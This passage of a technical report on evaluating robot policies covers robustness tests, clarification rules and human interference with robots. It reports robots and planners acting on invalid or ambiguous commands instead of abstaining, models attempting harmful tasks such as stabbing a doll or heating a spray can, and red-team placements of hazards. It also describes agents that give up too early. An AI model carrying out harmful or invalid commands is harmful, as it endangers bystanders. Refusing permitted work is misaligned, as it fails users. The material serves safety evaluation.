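Later research found that some policies are sensitive to wording, while others barely use the words. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the policy still picked up the salad dressing and moved to put it in the basket. When the dressing was missing, the arm reached for the dressing's usual place and grasped at empty space.

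Testing only with reworded commands would not reveal that a policy ignores its instructions, because such a policy behaves the same way whatever the wording. The tester also has to give commands that should change what the robot does.

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs in simulation. They wrote 1,413 commands that the robot could not validly carry out and paired each run with one in which the same policy received a valid command in the same scene. The table averages their results over the eight policies. The last column gives the share of runs in which the robot completed the original task anyway.

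| Problem with the command | Success with a valid command | Original task completed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 91% | 70% |
| Names something that isn't there | 90% | 64% |
| Describes a false location | 90% | 51% |
| Asks for something physically impossible | 92% | 47% |

A self-contradictory command made almost no difference to π0.5, which completed the original task in 93.8% of runs with such a command and 95.0% of runs with a valid one.

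Most robots that failed to complete an invalid command had not refused it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a policy succeeded with the valid command and failed with the invalid one. In these cases, the gripper still covered an average of 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the target, depending on the policy. They call this "Failed Persistence". A scorer who records only success or failure could easily mistake it for caution, so scorers should also record whether the arm moved towards the object.

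Telling a VLA to check the command first did not reliably help. For π0-FAST, adding such a prompt reduced completion under invalid commands by 21 points, but it also reduced success on valid ones by 39 points. The long preamble may be unfamiliar wording to the model. Training seems more promising. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hsieh and others, who trained a VLA to detect false premises and respond with a clarification or correction before acting.

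These numbers probably overstate how often a generalist policy would ignore its instructions in a home. The policies had learned the benchmark's 40 standard tasks, and the scene alone can be enough to identify the task. A robot that has learned many tasks on the same table has to use the instruction to choose between them.

### Planners that guess

A planner can refuse an unsuitable command or ask for clarification, but by default it usually does neither. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed six models 1,250 images of robot workspaces with 6,069 instructions that were ambiguous, impossible or otherwise unsuitable to carry out as given. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot tasks, abstained on 16.5%.

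On average, the six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the named object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4's most common error was to choose one of the candidates arbitrarily. Higher reasoning effort made abstention rarer, perhaps because it gave the model more opportunity to construct a workaround. These models are all older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so current rates may differ.

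A prompt with an explicit policy on when to abstain raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. This large increase suggests that the models could often detect the problem with an instruction but acted on it by default. However, every instruction in the benchmark called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many valid commands the prompt would block.

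Some of the labels are also debatable. Many people who ask for "the wooden block" when there are four similar ones would rather get any of them than be asked which one they meant. Excess caution is a risk too. *VLN-NF* (2026) added a "not found" answer to a navigation agent, and the agent could then give up before it had searched properly.

### Asking when unsure

A robot that never asks for clarification makes avoidable mistakes, but constant questions are tiresome. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for when a robot's planner should act and when it should ask. A language model lists several possible actions, including "none of these", and assigns each a probability. Those probabilities may be too high or too low, so a fixed rule such as "ask below 80%" cannot guarantee a given success rate. KnowNo instead sets the cut-off with conformal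 prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers.

Suppose engineers collect nine commands and record the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the correct action each time:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

Each example gets a score $s_i = 1 - p_i$, which is high when the model thought the correct action unlikely. If the engineers will tolerate an error rate of $\varepsilon = 20\%$, they take the $k$-th smallest score, where

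$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8.$$

The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$. If exactly one action remains, the robot does it, and otherwise it asks.

A tester says "pick up the mug" in front of two mugs. The model gives the blue mug 0.48, the white mug 0.41 and "none of these" 0.11. Two actions pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which mug to take. For "pick up the sponge", the model gives the sponge 0.75, a cloth 0.17 and "none of these" 0.08, so the robot picks up the sponge.

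With a tolerance of 10%, $k$ becomes 9 and the cut-off falls to 0.10. The cloth now passes the cut-off as well, so the robot asks about the sponge too. The robot has to ask more questions to make fewer mistakes, but with a model that better separates right actions from wrong ones, it can ask fewer questions for the same error rate.

The method guarantees that the actions it keeps include the correct one at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time, on average. This holds only if new commands come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A tester who invents commands to confuse the robot breaks that assumption. Engineers could restore the guarantee for a particular test by collecting a pool of difficult commands and drawing both the calibration and test examples from it at random. They would still know little about how well the method works on the next tester's commands.

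The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, so the robot may still drop the mug. The rule treats all mistakes alike, although fetching the wrong medicine is much worse than fetching the wrong mug. A stricter error tolerance for dangerous objects would help, provided the robot recognises them.

Google DeepMind tests related behaviour in ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark it introduced in July 2026. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person to step in when it is uncertain.

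### Changing the instruction during a task

When someone changes an instruction mid-task, the robot's response time also matters. If a planner takes new instructions only between skills, and a skill lasts eight seconds, the robot may continue for more than eight seconds after someone has said "no, the other one". A VLA that receives the current instruction with each new action chunk can respond within 0.6 s under the settings in the earlier worked example.

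But a VLA that receives the new words may not follow them. Suppose the robot is holding a mug just above the coaster when the tester asks it to put the mug back on the table. In nearly every training example with a similar image, the robot went on to place the mug on the coaster. A policy that relies heavily on the scene will probably finish the old task. The same correction should be easier to follow before the robot has lifted the mug, because the scene is then compatible with several tasks.

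Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Robotics* page that people can redirect its robots mid-task, but published success rates for doing this on physical robots are scarce. A useful test would be to give the same correction before the grasp, during the carry and after the release, and to record how long the arm keeps following the old instruction and whether the robot undoes what it has already done.

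### Unsafe requests

Early safety benchmarks mostly consisted of questions for models to answer. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of safety questions in text and images. It also tested whether giving models written rules, or "constitutions", improved their answers. The *Gemini Robotics* (2025) evaluations scored models on how often their safety judgements agreed with people's, using material that included scenarios drawn from real injury reports.

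*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and rules for particular robot bodies, such as limits on how much they may lift. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

A model that answers questions well may still behave unsafely when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but in simulation Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Such failures happened mainly because the models often misunderstood their surroundings. The experiments were designed to expose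 failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

The most direct evidence from physical robots comes from RoboHarm, which the evaluation group Robocurve published in September 2026. Three models each controlled a pair of robot arms for 100 trials, 20 on each of five hazardous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a can of compressed air on a stove. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counted 22 explicit refusals in the 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model on one task.

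A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), gives the rates for each model. GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of trials and completed 62% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of trials and attempted the task in the rest. MolmoAct2, a VLA, never refused but completed only 6%. It ranks as the safest of the three by completed harm only because it was the least capable, and with better motor skills it would presumably have done more damage.

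The doll task is hard to interpret because a model that recognises the doll may reasonably treat the task as harmless to people. The spray can task is better evidence because heating a spray can is dangerous no matter who asks.

A robot that refuses dangerous commands can still cause harm while following harmless ones. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary instructions unchanged in simulation and placed a hazardous or fragile object where the arm was likely to come into contact with it, then adjusted the object's position up to ten times. Across six VLAs, this triggered the intended unsafe behaviour in 65% to 96% of episodes, none of which would have been blocked by a filter that checks only the instruction.

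### When refusing is dangerous

Many of these benchmarks treat refusal as the safe answer. Refusing is usually safe if the robot has not yet moved, because the scene stays as it was, but it may not be safe once the robot is holding something.

Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove when someone says "put it on the chair". If the planner refuses and stops, the arm is left holding a hot pan in the middle of the kitchen, perhaps at a child's head height, and opening the gripper would be worse. The robot should decline to use the chair, put the pan back on the stove or another heatproof surface, turn off the burner if it can, and then explain. These steps require working perception and motor skills, so the safe response can be harder than the original task.

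Refusing a request can also do harm when carrying it out would prevent that harm. If someone shouts "turn that off" while a towel is burning on one of two lit burners, the robot would waste time by asking which burner they mean. It could turn off both, since turning off the other burner would do little harm.

*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) comes closer to testing these distinctions. Its RoboRisk benchmark has 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, with separate categories for refusing a task, repairing a plan and handling hazards that appear during execution. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, generally showed high rates of harm. Huang's safeguard checks the task, each action and each irreversible step separately, and reduced harm for all six models while largely preserving task completion. Checking each action seems better suited to the hot pan than a single decision at the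 start, because the check can account for what the robot is holding.

Stopping when a person comes close has the same limitation. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop. Stopping makes sense for an empty gripper, but less so for one tipping boiling water out of a pan. Google DeepMind cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this kind of stop "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

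Testers can examine how the timing of an unsafe command affects the robot's response by giving the same command before the robot picks anything up, while it is carrying an object, and just before it lets go. They can use cold water or a weighted dummy in place of the real hazard. They should score the final state of the robot and the room, including what the robot is still holding and what is still switched on. They also need to include valid commands in the trials.

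## How members of the public interfere with robots

Researchers chose nearly all the perturbations described so far, usually because they expected a policy to fail under them. People outside laboratories interfere with robots for their own reasons, and field studies and news reports give some idea of how. These accounts are the best available guide to which perturbations a realistic test should include, although nearly all of them concern robots that move around in public, not arms that handle objects.

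### Children and a robot in a shopping centre

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues studied how children treated a social robot in a shopping centre. Children repeatedly blocked its path and insulted it, and some kicked or punched it. The researchers combined a statistical model of when abuse occurs with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and move somewhere safer before it started, such as a busier part of the building.

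This reduced the number of incidents. But Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape, so the children still disrupted its work. They add that polite, strong or emotional words do not seem to help much, and that paying someone to watch the robot often defeats the purpose of having one.

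Over 13 days, some of the same researchers interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had physically abused the robot, and asked them why. Most said that they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it, and about half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, 74% of the children described the robot as human-like. Young children don't always explain their motives reliably to adults, but curiosity is a plausible motive. It matters for testing because a child who wants a reaction will probably repeat whatever produced the last one.

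Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, studied nine children who seriously abused a robot and derived a model of escalation with four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. In larger samples, children were more likely to approach when other children were already there, and more likely to start mild or physical abuse when another child was doing the same. Children already hitting the robot were more likely to go further when others joined in or encouraged them. These are correlations, and a boisterous group of friends might have behaved badly without any imitation. But the findings suggest that testing with one person at a time leaves out much of what drives the worst behaviour.

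The samples also suggest, very roughly, that around one in five visiting children physically abused the robot. One set of recordings covered 12 hours and 522 visiting children, or about 44 an hour. Another covered 40 hours and included 363 children who physically abused the robot, or about nine an hour. The estimate assumes that children visited at the same rate in both sets. It could easily be too high, since the researchers may have selected hours with a lot of abuse, and it applies only to children near this kind of robot.

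Nishiwaki and colleagues tried to stop the first child before others joined in, by making the robot act angry. They gave it an anger level $\eta$ between 0 and 100, which changes over $t$ seconds as follows:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \min(100,\ \eta + 2t) & \text{while someone blocks the robot,} \\ \max(0,\ \eta - 0.5t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot shows mild anger from a level of 65 and strong anger from 95. Starting from zero, a child has to block it for 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 47.5 seconds to see strong anger. In a laboratory experiment with children, a "furious" robot that spoke loudly and fast and swung its arm reduced how often they obstructed it, but quiet anger and scolding did not. The researchers chose the timings and did not measure how long children persist, but the timings suggest that they were preparing for much longer interference than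 a quick push of a mug.

### What adults will do when told to

Experiments show that adults will damage a robot if someone in charge asks them to. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants believed that they were giving another person electric shocks. Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated the experiment with a robot in place of the person in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*. The robot shook its arms and begged participants to stop. All 20 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied. Bartneck and Hu did not test a group with a human victim, so the 40% comes from different people in a different decade.

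In Bartneck and Hu's second experiment, 25 students played with a small crawling robot for three minutes, then the experimenter handed them a hammer and told them to "kill" it. Seventeen of the robots lost at least one piece. Some of the robots had one light sensor half-disabled, which made them worse at following a flashlight, and students hit these about three times as often as the ones that worked properly. If people in public behave similarly, a robot that fumbles could attract rougher treatment than one that works well, and a weak policy would then face harder conditions than a strong one. The evidence for this is thin. Bartneck and Hu call their results more an indication than solid proof, and they could not measure hesitation because a camera fault lost the audio for two thirds of the participants.

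Neither experiment provides much evidence of how often people attack robots unprompted, because the participants were obeying instructions, and several said they felt bad about it. Experiments without such instructions have the opposite problem, since people who know a researcher is watching tend to behave well. Field observation avoids both problems.

### Attacks and protests in the street

Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010), in *How safe are service robots in urban environments*, watched how people in towns behaved around robots. Young people were extremely curious and "quite often" aggressive. Their definition of bullying a robot covers attempts to damage it or impede its work. This is useful for testing because either can make a policy fail its task. Brščić and colleagues, summarising these observations, mention kicks, punches and slaps, and say that these happened only when the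 robot was unattended. An engineer standing beside the arm during a test may therefore discourage the behaviour the test is meant to reproduce.

The best-known early case is hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia in 2015. According to IEEE Spectrum, it had already travelled thousands of miles with help from strangers, and the vandals were apparently adults. Yamada and colleagues cite press reports on the case, including one that questioned footage said to show the attack. They also cite reports that police arrested a drunk man in 2015 for kicking a SoftBank robot in Japan, and another in 2017 for knocking over a Knightscope security robot in California.

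Delivery robots have since given many more people the chance to interfere with robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes several incidents in American cities within a year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves knocking a robot over and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views.

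Some people stop robots without violence. If a robot waits for people to move, someone can block it by staying in front of it. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports on Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who regularly stood in front of delivery robots. Police arrested her in October 2026 after she blocked an Uber Eats robot. She considers this protected protest and intends to fight the ticket, according to KYW Newsradio's *Retired Penn professor arrested for blocking delivery robot says she won’t stop* (2026).

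Some people interfere to help. In Los Angeles, a passer-by named Jag Gonzalez found a delivery robot lying face down and set it back on its wheels, as he had done for other robots. Three hours later he saw another man kicking the same robot. Helpers get little attention in adversarial testing, but they also change the scene without warning. Someone who pushes a mug towards a robot arm to help it could make it miss just as easily as someone who wants it to fail.

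These anecdotes can't be used to calculate how often people interfere with robots on the street. That would require the total number of incidents and some measure of exposure, such as hours of operation, deliveries or people passed. News reports supply neither, since they favour dramatic attacks and leave out the thousands of people who walk past. The Sacramento attack may even have happened because of the camera. Delivery companies presumably know how many hours their robots run and how often someone tips one over, so their figures would be much more informative than more anecdotes.

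### A description of deployment adversaries

Deployment adversaries are people who interfere with a robot once it is in ordinary use. Many mean no harm. The table is a rough list of the kinds that appear in the evidence. The first two rows draw on field studies, and each of the others is based on a handful of reported cases.

| Person | Alone or in a group | Apparent motive | Persistence | What they do |
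|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious passer-by | Either | To see a reaction | Often once | Stands in the way, covers a sensor |
| Child | Often in a group | Curiosity or fun | Repeated, can escalate | Blocks, insults, kicks, punches |
| Protester | Alone | Principle | Returns on other days | Stands in the way |
| Drunk or angry adult | Usually alone | Hostility | One or several blows | Kicks, tips, throws |
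| Crowd or people filming | Group | An audience, hostility to AI | A burst of attacks | Surrounds, pounds, slams |
| Helper | Alone | Kindness | Whenever the robot seems stuck | Lifts, turns or moves it |

Most of these people use their hands, feet and body weight. The news reports describe kicks and shoves but not how hard they were, so testers cannot use them to decide how much force to apply. The Business Times also mentions defaced robots, and defacing one takes at least a pen or paint. Paint on a camera lens would be a far more severe perturbation than a hand waved in front of it, because the paint stays until someone cleans it off.

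In a typical laboratory test, by contrast, one adult who knows how the robot works moves one object, usually once, and then takes their hand away. They usually don't touch the robot itself. Pulling an object from the gripper or twisting against the arm is closer to what members of the public do, but the researchers in *RL-100* resisted a robot's unscrewing motion for four seconds at most.

The laboratory test is harder in one respect, because an informed tester knows to move the mug just as the gripper comes down, when the policy has least time to respond. A curious child would hit that moment only by luck. The policy's average success rate could therefore be lower after a tester's well-timed push than after a push from a member of the public.

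Persistence works the other way. Suppose a policy recovers from each perturbation with probability $r$, independently of the others. If someone interferes $k$ times, the chance that it recovers every time is

$$P(\text{recovers } k \text{ times}) = r^k.$$

The recovery rates in *FlowDPG*, 78% before further training and 92% afterwards, differ by only 14 percentage points, but if attempts were independent, the chances of recovering from five interruptions in a row would be 29% and 66%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because some scenes are harder than others and a person may learn which trick works. A policy can also handle one kind of repeated interference very well, like the robot in *RL-100* that always pushed its block into place although someone kept dragging it away. But testers who perturb each rollout only once will learn little about how a policy copes with a child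 who keeps interfering for fun.

The field evidence suggests several additions to the usual perturbations. A tester could keep a hand over the target for half a minute or more to see whether the robot waits safely or tries to push through. A tester could also take the object away each time the robot picks it up, until the tester gets bored. Two people could interfere at once, with one covering a camera while the other moves the object. Someone unfamiliar with robots could try to help whenever the arm seems stuck. None of these needs much force. Testers can include them without knowing how common they are, but would need to know how often each occurs to combine the results into a forecast of how often the robot would fail in public.

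### From mobile robots to arms

People's motives for interfering with robots probably carry over to robot arms better than their methods do. People who are curious about a robot that stops when they block it are likely to be curious about an arm that stops when they reach towards it. Any safety feature that halts the arm near a person also gives that person an easy way to prevent it from working. A delivery robot can try to drive around someone, but an arm fixed to a counter cannot move away, so it cannot use the escape method that worked in the shopping centre.

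People can also interfere with an arm in more ways. To disrupt a mobile robot, they mostly have to block it, tip it over or damage it, but they can disrupt an arm by touching only the objects it handles. Taking a cup takes little effort and carries little risk of arrest, so it may happen more often than attacks on the robot itself. This is a guess that cannot be tested with the evidence from streets and shopping centres. Tipping matters less for a bolted-down arm, although a humanoid or an arm on a wheeled base can still fall. Someone who grabs a moving arm can also get hurt, which limits how closely a test should imitate the public.

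Shops are probably the closest match to the field studies because they have strangers, children, groups and periods when no employee is watching. Customers may also put things into the workspace, such as a bag on the counter or an unwanted item in the wrong tray. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard note that robots outside factories work near bystanders who may not know how the robots function, and that some operators have little or no training. Testers of a shop robot should therefore recruit some people who have never seen it, since engineers who know where its cameras are will find it hard to ignore that knowledge.

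In homes, fewer people meet the robot, but the same people meet it every day. Crowds and drunk strangers should be rare, but children and their friends will often be alone with it. The novelty may wear off, and the shopping-centre figures would then overstate the problem after the first few weeks. Familiarity could also increase interference, because a child with months to experiment can discover which object confuses the robot and use it every time. Short field studies of passing visitors can't show which effect is larger. Much household interference will be accidental, as when someone who wants a drink takes the mug the robot was about to pick up.

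Factories are the setting least like those in the public studies. Fences or restricted access keep most strangers out, and the people near the arm usually know what it is for. They are more likely to interfere because they are in a hurry, for example by straightening a part that the robot is about to grasp or taking over a task that it does slowly. A worker who resents the robot could do more precise damage than a passer-by because the worker knows its routine. The informed adult in a typical laboratory test is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the people around a factory arm, provided that the test lets this person interfere repeatedly and handle the parts as a busy colleague would.

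## Scripted and free-form test protocols

In a scripted protocol, testers fix the type, size and timing of each perturbation before the first rollout, whereas in a free-form protocol they choose each one in response to what the robot has been doing.

### What each result means

Suppose a policy fails with probability $f(z)$ when a tester applies perturbation $z$, such as sliding the mug 10 cm to the left just before the grasp. A scripted test draws its perturbations from a stated distribution $D$, so its failure rate estimates

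$$p_D = \sum_z D(z)\, f(z).$$

This number depends on $D$ as much as on the policy. In *DA-GRD* (2026), for example, a simulated robot has to find an object by touch after a hidden shift of up to 50 mm along each axis and a turn of up to 45°. The researchers chose 45° because their method covers turns up to that angle, so the result doesn't show how the robot would do with an object turned by 90°.

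In a free-form session, the tester's own choices take the place of $D$, and they change as the tester learns. Suppose a policy fails after 10% of slides made early in the approach and 60% of those made late:

| Who chooses the slides | Share made late | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A script with equal numbers of each | 50% | 35% |
| A tester who has noticed the weakness | 90% | 55% |
| A household where late slides are rare | 5% | 12.5% |

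The policy is the same in every row. The scripted test's 35% failure rate also differs from the household's, but if testers report early and late slides separately, readers can recalculate the total for a different mix of the two. Readers can't do this if testers report only that 55% of attempts failed in a free-form session.

A free-form session shows which failures a given tester could produce in a given time. If the tester finds none, that is only weak evidence that the policy is robust, since a more inventive tester, or the same one with another hour, might have found one.

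*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* includes results of both kinds. Without human interference, the robot approached and opened a push door in 11 of 11 trials and a pull door in 12 of 12. These trials are enough to estimate a success rate, though only for one laboratory door on one night. The success rate under human interference can't be estimated from the single run described earlier.

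Letting evaluators choose the tasks can work well for ranking policies. In *RoboArena*, Atreya and colleagues used 4,284 rollouts to build a reference ranking of seven policies. Paired comparisons on tasks the evaluators chose matched this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The fixed tasks varied too little, and an evaluator's odd choice of task affected both policies in a pair equally. But these evaluators arranged the scene before the robot started and were not trying to make the policies fail. A tester who improvises during the run will treat the two policies differently. Scripts are also best at varying one condition at a time, which Atreya and colleagues acknowledge is hard with their design.

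### A script for an interrupted grasp

In an illustrative script for the mug task, the tester pulls the mug out of the gripper just after the gripper closes. A thin cord runs from the base of the plastic mug, through a smooth ring clamped to the edge of the table, to a handheld force gauge. An adjustable stopper on the cord jams in the ring once the mug has moved far enough.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
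| Trigger event | The computer sounds a tone when the fingers have stopped closing for 0.2 s with the mug between them |
| Direction | Left or right along the table, following a random list drawn up beforehand |
| Force | Rises steadily to at most 20 N within 1 s of the start of the pull; the tester lets go if the grip holds |
| Distance | 15 cm, set by the stopper |
| Tool | Cord, ring and force gauge, also fitted in nominal trials but left slack |
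| Repeats | 10 starting positions × 2 directions × 2 pulls = 40 per policy, plus 20 nominal trials |
| Time limit | 20 s to grasp the mug, then 20 s from the end of the pull (from the tone in nominal trials) |
| Success | The coaster fully supports the mug and the gripper is open |
| Reset | Return the arm to its home pose, match the mug, coaster and cord to a reference photograph, and zero the gauge |
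| Allowed deviation | Mug within 5 mm and its handle within 5° of the photograph; pull starts within 0.5 s of the tone; peak force no more than 22 N |
| Discard rule | Discard and repeat a trial only if the set-up or pull was outside these limits or the equipment failed |
| Always keep | Trials in which the robot never grasps the mug, the grip withstands the pull, or the mug tips over |

The person who applies the discard rule should see the measurements up to the end of the pull but not what the robot did next. Otherwise, they may be tempted to look for a botched pull only when the robot has failed. If 20 of 40 trials end in failure and five of those failures are discarded, the failure rate falls from 50% to 43% (15 of 35).

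The trials in the last row need separate counts, because a trial in which the gripper withstands the pull tests the gripper's strength but not the policy's ability to recover. The log should also record the gripper's angle, because a pull to the left may slide the mug out between the fingers in one rollout and press it against a finger in another.

A trial's time limit can affect the success rate more than the perturbation does. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, operators ended a physical rollout only when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or stopped making progress. One policy turned a mug the right way up in 84% of these rollouts. Applying the fixed time limit from the study's simulator to the same recordings reduced its success rate to 46%.

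Many written tests are less precise than this script. In one of the six robustness settings in *RobotAgentBench*, by Mao and colleagues, a visible hand moves a product to another position on the same shelf level as the robot approaches. The perturbation is realistic, but one person following that description might move a bottle 5 cm and another 30 cm.

### Making a perturbation repeatable

Testers can trigger a perturbation at a set time or when a particular event occurs. In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang and colleagues timed the fastest undisturbed success for each skill on their physical robot and used it to set early, middle and late interference times. They spread these times across different layouts so that late interference would not always coincide with a hard layout. Set times are simple to use, but they don't account for the robot's progress. If the fastest success takes 8 s and the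 tester interferes at 6 s, a rollout that would have taken 12 s is only half finished.

An event trigger times a perturbation by the robot's progress. In the simulated tests in *Spatial Attention* (2026), the object moves once the gripper comes within a set distance. Even so, two policies may not face the same perturbation. *ActOR* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots in operating rooms, used the same type of perturbation and the same random seed for both of its methods in each trial, but notes that the perturbation could still differ, for instance because the robot approached a different object first.

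A person also needs time to react to a trigger. If the tester takes 0.25 s to react to a tone, a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s travels 5 cm before the tester starts to move. When the trigger is a set time on a clock, the computer can count down to it, which removes most of this delay. With an event trigger, the tone has to come slightly early or the script has to allow for the delay. Freezing the arm, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids the problem but doesn't test how the robot copes with a change while it is moving.

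Machines can repeat a movement more precisely than people. In the physical tests for *Spatial Attention*, a motorised camera slider moved a cube sideways while the robot tried to grasp it, and the researchers set the slider at five angles to vary the direction. *STDArm* (2025) moved the robot's base instead of the object, using a machine in some tests and a person in others. In one test, a motorised screw moved the base at 12 cm/s. In another, a person shook it without visual feedback and without knowing which algorithm was running. The shaking was less repeatable, but the person could not time it to help or hinder a particular grasp. A test that relies on a motor should still include some trials with a human hand in view.

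A simulated person's behavior can be hard to repeat too. *Tripwire* (2026) introduces 168 kitchen scenes in which a simulated person reacts to the robot. Every method starts from the same state, but once the methods act differently, the person may also react differently. The researchers also ran each scene without the person for comparison.

Pull-force tests have the best-developed precedents. In *Performance Metrics and Test Methods for Robotic Hands*, Falco, Van Wyk and Messina (2018) describe draft tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the slip-resistance test, a fixed robotic hand grips a plastic pipe at full power. A motor pulls on the pipe by a cable and spring while a load cell records the force until the pipe visibly slips. They ran the test ten times for each of two hands and four pipe sizes. For a grasp-strength test, they suggest returning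 the object to a marked outline after each grasp, a method that works equally well for a mug.

The spring makes the force rise at a controlled rate. If its stiffness is $k$ and the motor moves at speed $v$, then until the object slips,

$$F(t) = kvt.$$

Pulling a 200 N/m spring at 5 cm/s adds 10 N of force each second, but the spring would be a poor choice for snatching a light mug. At 20 N it stores $F^2/2k = 1$ J, enough to fling a 300 g mug at up to 2.6 m/s when the grip fails. The script above therefore uses a cord that barely stretches.

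Before running any policy, testers can close the gripper on a mug and measure the force at which the mug slips. If it slips at 12 N, a scripted 20 N pull will normally free it. If it holds until 40 N, the same pull would test the gripper's strength and almost never the policy's ability to recover from a lost grasp.

The standards body ASTM International is formalizing similar tests. Its *Standard Practice for Grasp-Type Robot End-Effectors* (2026) describes an object with built-in load cells that measure both the grip and outside forces on the object. The slip-resistance test is still listed as a proposal under ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.05 on Grasping and Manipulation*. Another proposal, *WK92144* (2024), covers disturbing a workpiece while a mobile robot arm works on it, and includes a dedicated device for doing so. Its motivating example is heavy equipment passing by, which is closer to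 an accidental jolt in a factory than to a person snatching a mug. None of the NIST or ASTM grasp tests measures whether a policy tries again after it loses an object, and Falco and colleagues deliberately test the hand separately from the arm and cameras.

### Restoring the same scene for every policy

To compare policies fairly, testers also have to rebuild the starting scene many times. Barreiros and colleagues rebuilt scenes to test two kinds of controlled change. To change the station, they kept the object layouts but ran the policy on a robot absent from that task's fine-tuning data. Their stations differ in camera and arm setup. To change the objects, they tested at least five new versions of each important object and added varying amounts of familiar and new clutter. They placed the task objects first, in positions sampled from their simulator, then gradually added the clutter.

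They used 50 starting layouts for each task and condition. The operator ran every policy once on each layout, in random order, before moving on to the next, so changes in daylight affected all the policies about equally. Overlaying a reference image on the camera view worked well for flat objects, but tall ones looked distorted when the image came from a different station. Operators sometimes misplaced an object, used a similar but incorrect one, or left one out.

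Testing new objects and a new station separately revealed a difference that a single "robustness" score would have hidden. With new objects, a general policy without task-specific fine-tuning did about as well as policies trained on a single task, but at a new station it did worse.

Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, used a similar design to compare five versions of π0.5. They divided the test into 28 blocks, each with one instruction and one layout restored from reference photographs. Each version ran three times per block, for $28 \times 5 \times 3 = 420$ trials. The operator saw only anonymous labels. The versions generate movements from random noise, so the researchers matched the noise as well.

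Ten blocks used a main camera image blurred in software, so the blur can be repeated exactly. Another 11 used new layouts for a task in which the robot has to take the lid off a pot. The typical distance from a new layout to the nearest training layout was 51 mm, compared with 27 mm between neighbouring training layouts. Other testers could use these figures to create layouts that are similarly unfamiliar to the robot.

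Three trials on the same layout are not three independent tests, because a layout that defeats a policy once will probably defeat it again. Kim and colleagues therefore compared whole blocks. Across the 21 blocks with a changed image or layout, their preferred policy beat the baseline in 11 and tied in the rest. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this lopsided among the 11 untied blocks would have a probability of

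$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{11} \approx 0.001.$$

They excluded five more blocks, in which the pot's lid started on the mat, because they could not reproduce those layouts reliably. They decided this before scoring, so the results could not influence the decision. But the exclusion leaves out a fairly common situation, since the robot picked up the lid from the mat in a quarter of the 100 pot demonstrations.

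### The free-form version

A free-form session needs rules too, or nobody can tell how hard the tester tried. This is the equivalent for the interrupted grasp:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find as many different ways as possible to stop the robot from delivering the mug after it loses its grasp |
| Time budget | 90 minutes, including resets |
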